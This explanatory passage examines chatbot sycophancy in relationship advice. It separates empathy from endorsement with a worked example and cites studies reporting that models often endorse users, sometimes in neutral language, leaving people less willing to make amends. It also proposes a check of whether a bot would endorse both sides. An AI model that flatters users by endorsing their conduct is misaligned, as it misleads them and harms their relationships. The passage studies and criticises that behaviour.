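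Lembke, quoted in FlowingData's *ChatGPT causing relationship issues* (2025), considers empathy and validation important in any mental health treatment but says "it can't stop with empathy and validation". In Lembke's view, a good therapist also helps people see their blind spots and the other person's side.

A chatbot can be built to do more than agree, but there is only modest evidence that this helps. In a trial of Amanda, a chatbot for relationship problems, one session helped about as much as a writing exercise (Scimex's *Can a chatbot help couples through their disagreements?*).

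### Telling empathy from endorsement

Empathy acknowledges what a person feels, while endorsement approves of what they did or believe. Suppose Maya's sister forgot to collect Maya's son from school, and Maya screamed at her in front of the other parents. A chatbot could reply in any of these ways:

| Reply to Maya | Empathy | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| "You must have been terrified when the school rang." | Yes | No |
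| "You must have been terrified. She had it coming." | Yes | Yes |
| "A forceful response to negligence is proportionate." | No | Yes |
| "Screaming at her in public was unfair." | No | No |

Tone is a poor guide to whether a reply endorses the user. The third reply sounds detached but takes Maya's side completely. According to Stanford University (2026), models often endorse users in neutral, academic language, as in a reply to someone who had pretended to a girlfriend that they were unemployed. Agreement with the user's words is also a poor guide. If someone writes that they think they did something wrong, the reply "You did what's right for you" contradicts what they said but still endorses them.

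The first experiment by Cheng and colleagues varied warmth and endorsement separately, as in the table, and gives some evidence that the distinction between them matters. Endorsement made people feel more in the right and less willing to make amends, but a warm, human-like tone had no significant effect on either. A company could therefore make a chatbot warmer without making its users more stubborn, but giving a sycophantic chatbot a colder tone wouldn't fix the problem.

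One practical check is to have the other person tell the story. If Maya's sister described the same afternoon, the chatbot could, without contradiction, tell her that being screamed at must have been humiliating and tell Maya that she must have been terrified. But if it tells Maya that her sister deserved it and tells the sister that she didn't, it is siding with whoever is typing.

The check also protects people who wrongly blame themselves. A chatbot that tells the man with the passcode that he has a right to privacy should tell his partner the same. If it does, its endorsement is a judgement about the situation rather than flattery.

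People leave things out when they describe real events, so two accounts of the same story rarely match. Researchers can avoid this problem by rewriting one account from the other person's point of view while keeping the facts the same. A user in the middle of a quarrel can't do that, and may mistake sympathy for approval, as people did when Cheng and colleagues tested neutral replies. The chatbot can reduce that risk by asking about the absent person, for instance by asking Maya what her sister said when she realised she had forgotten.
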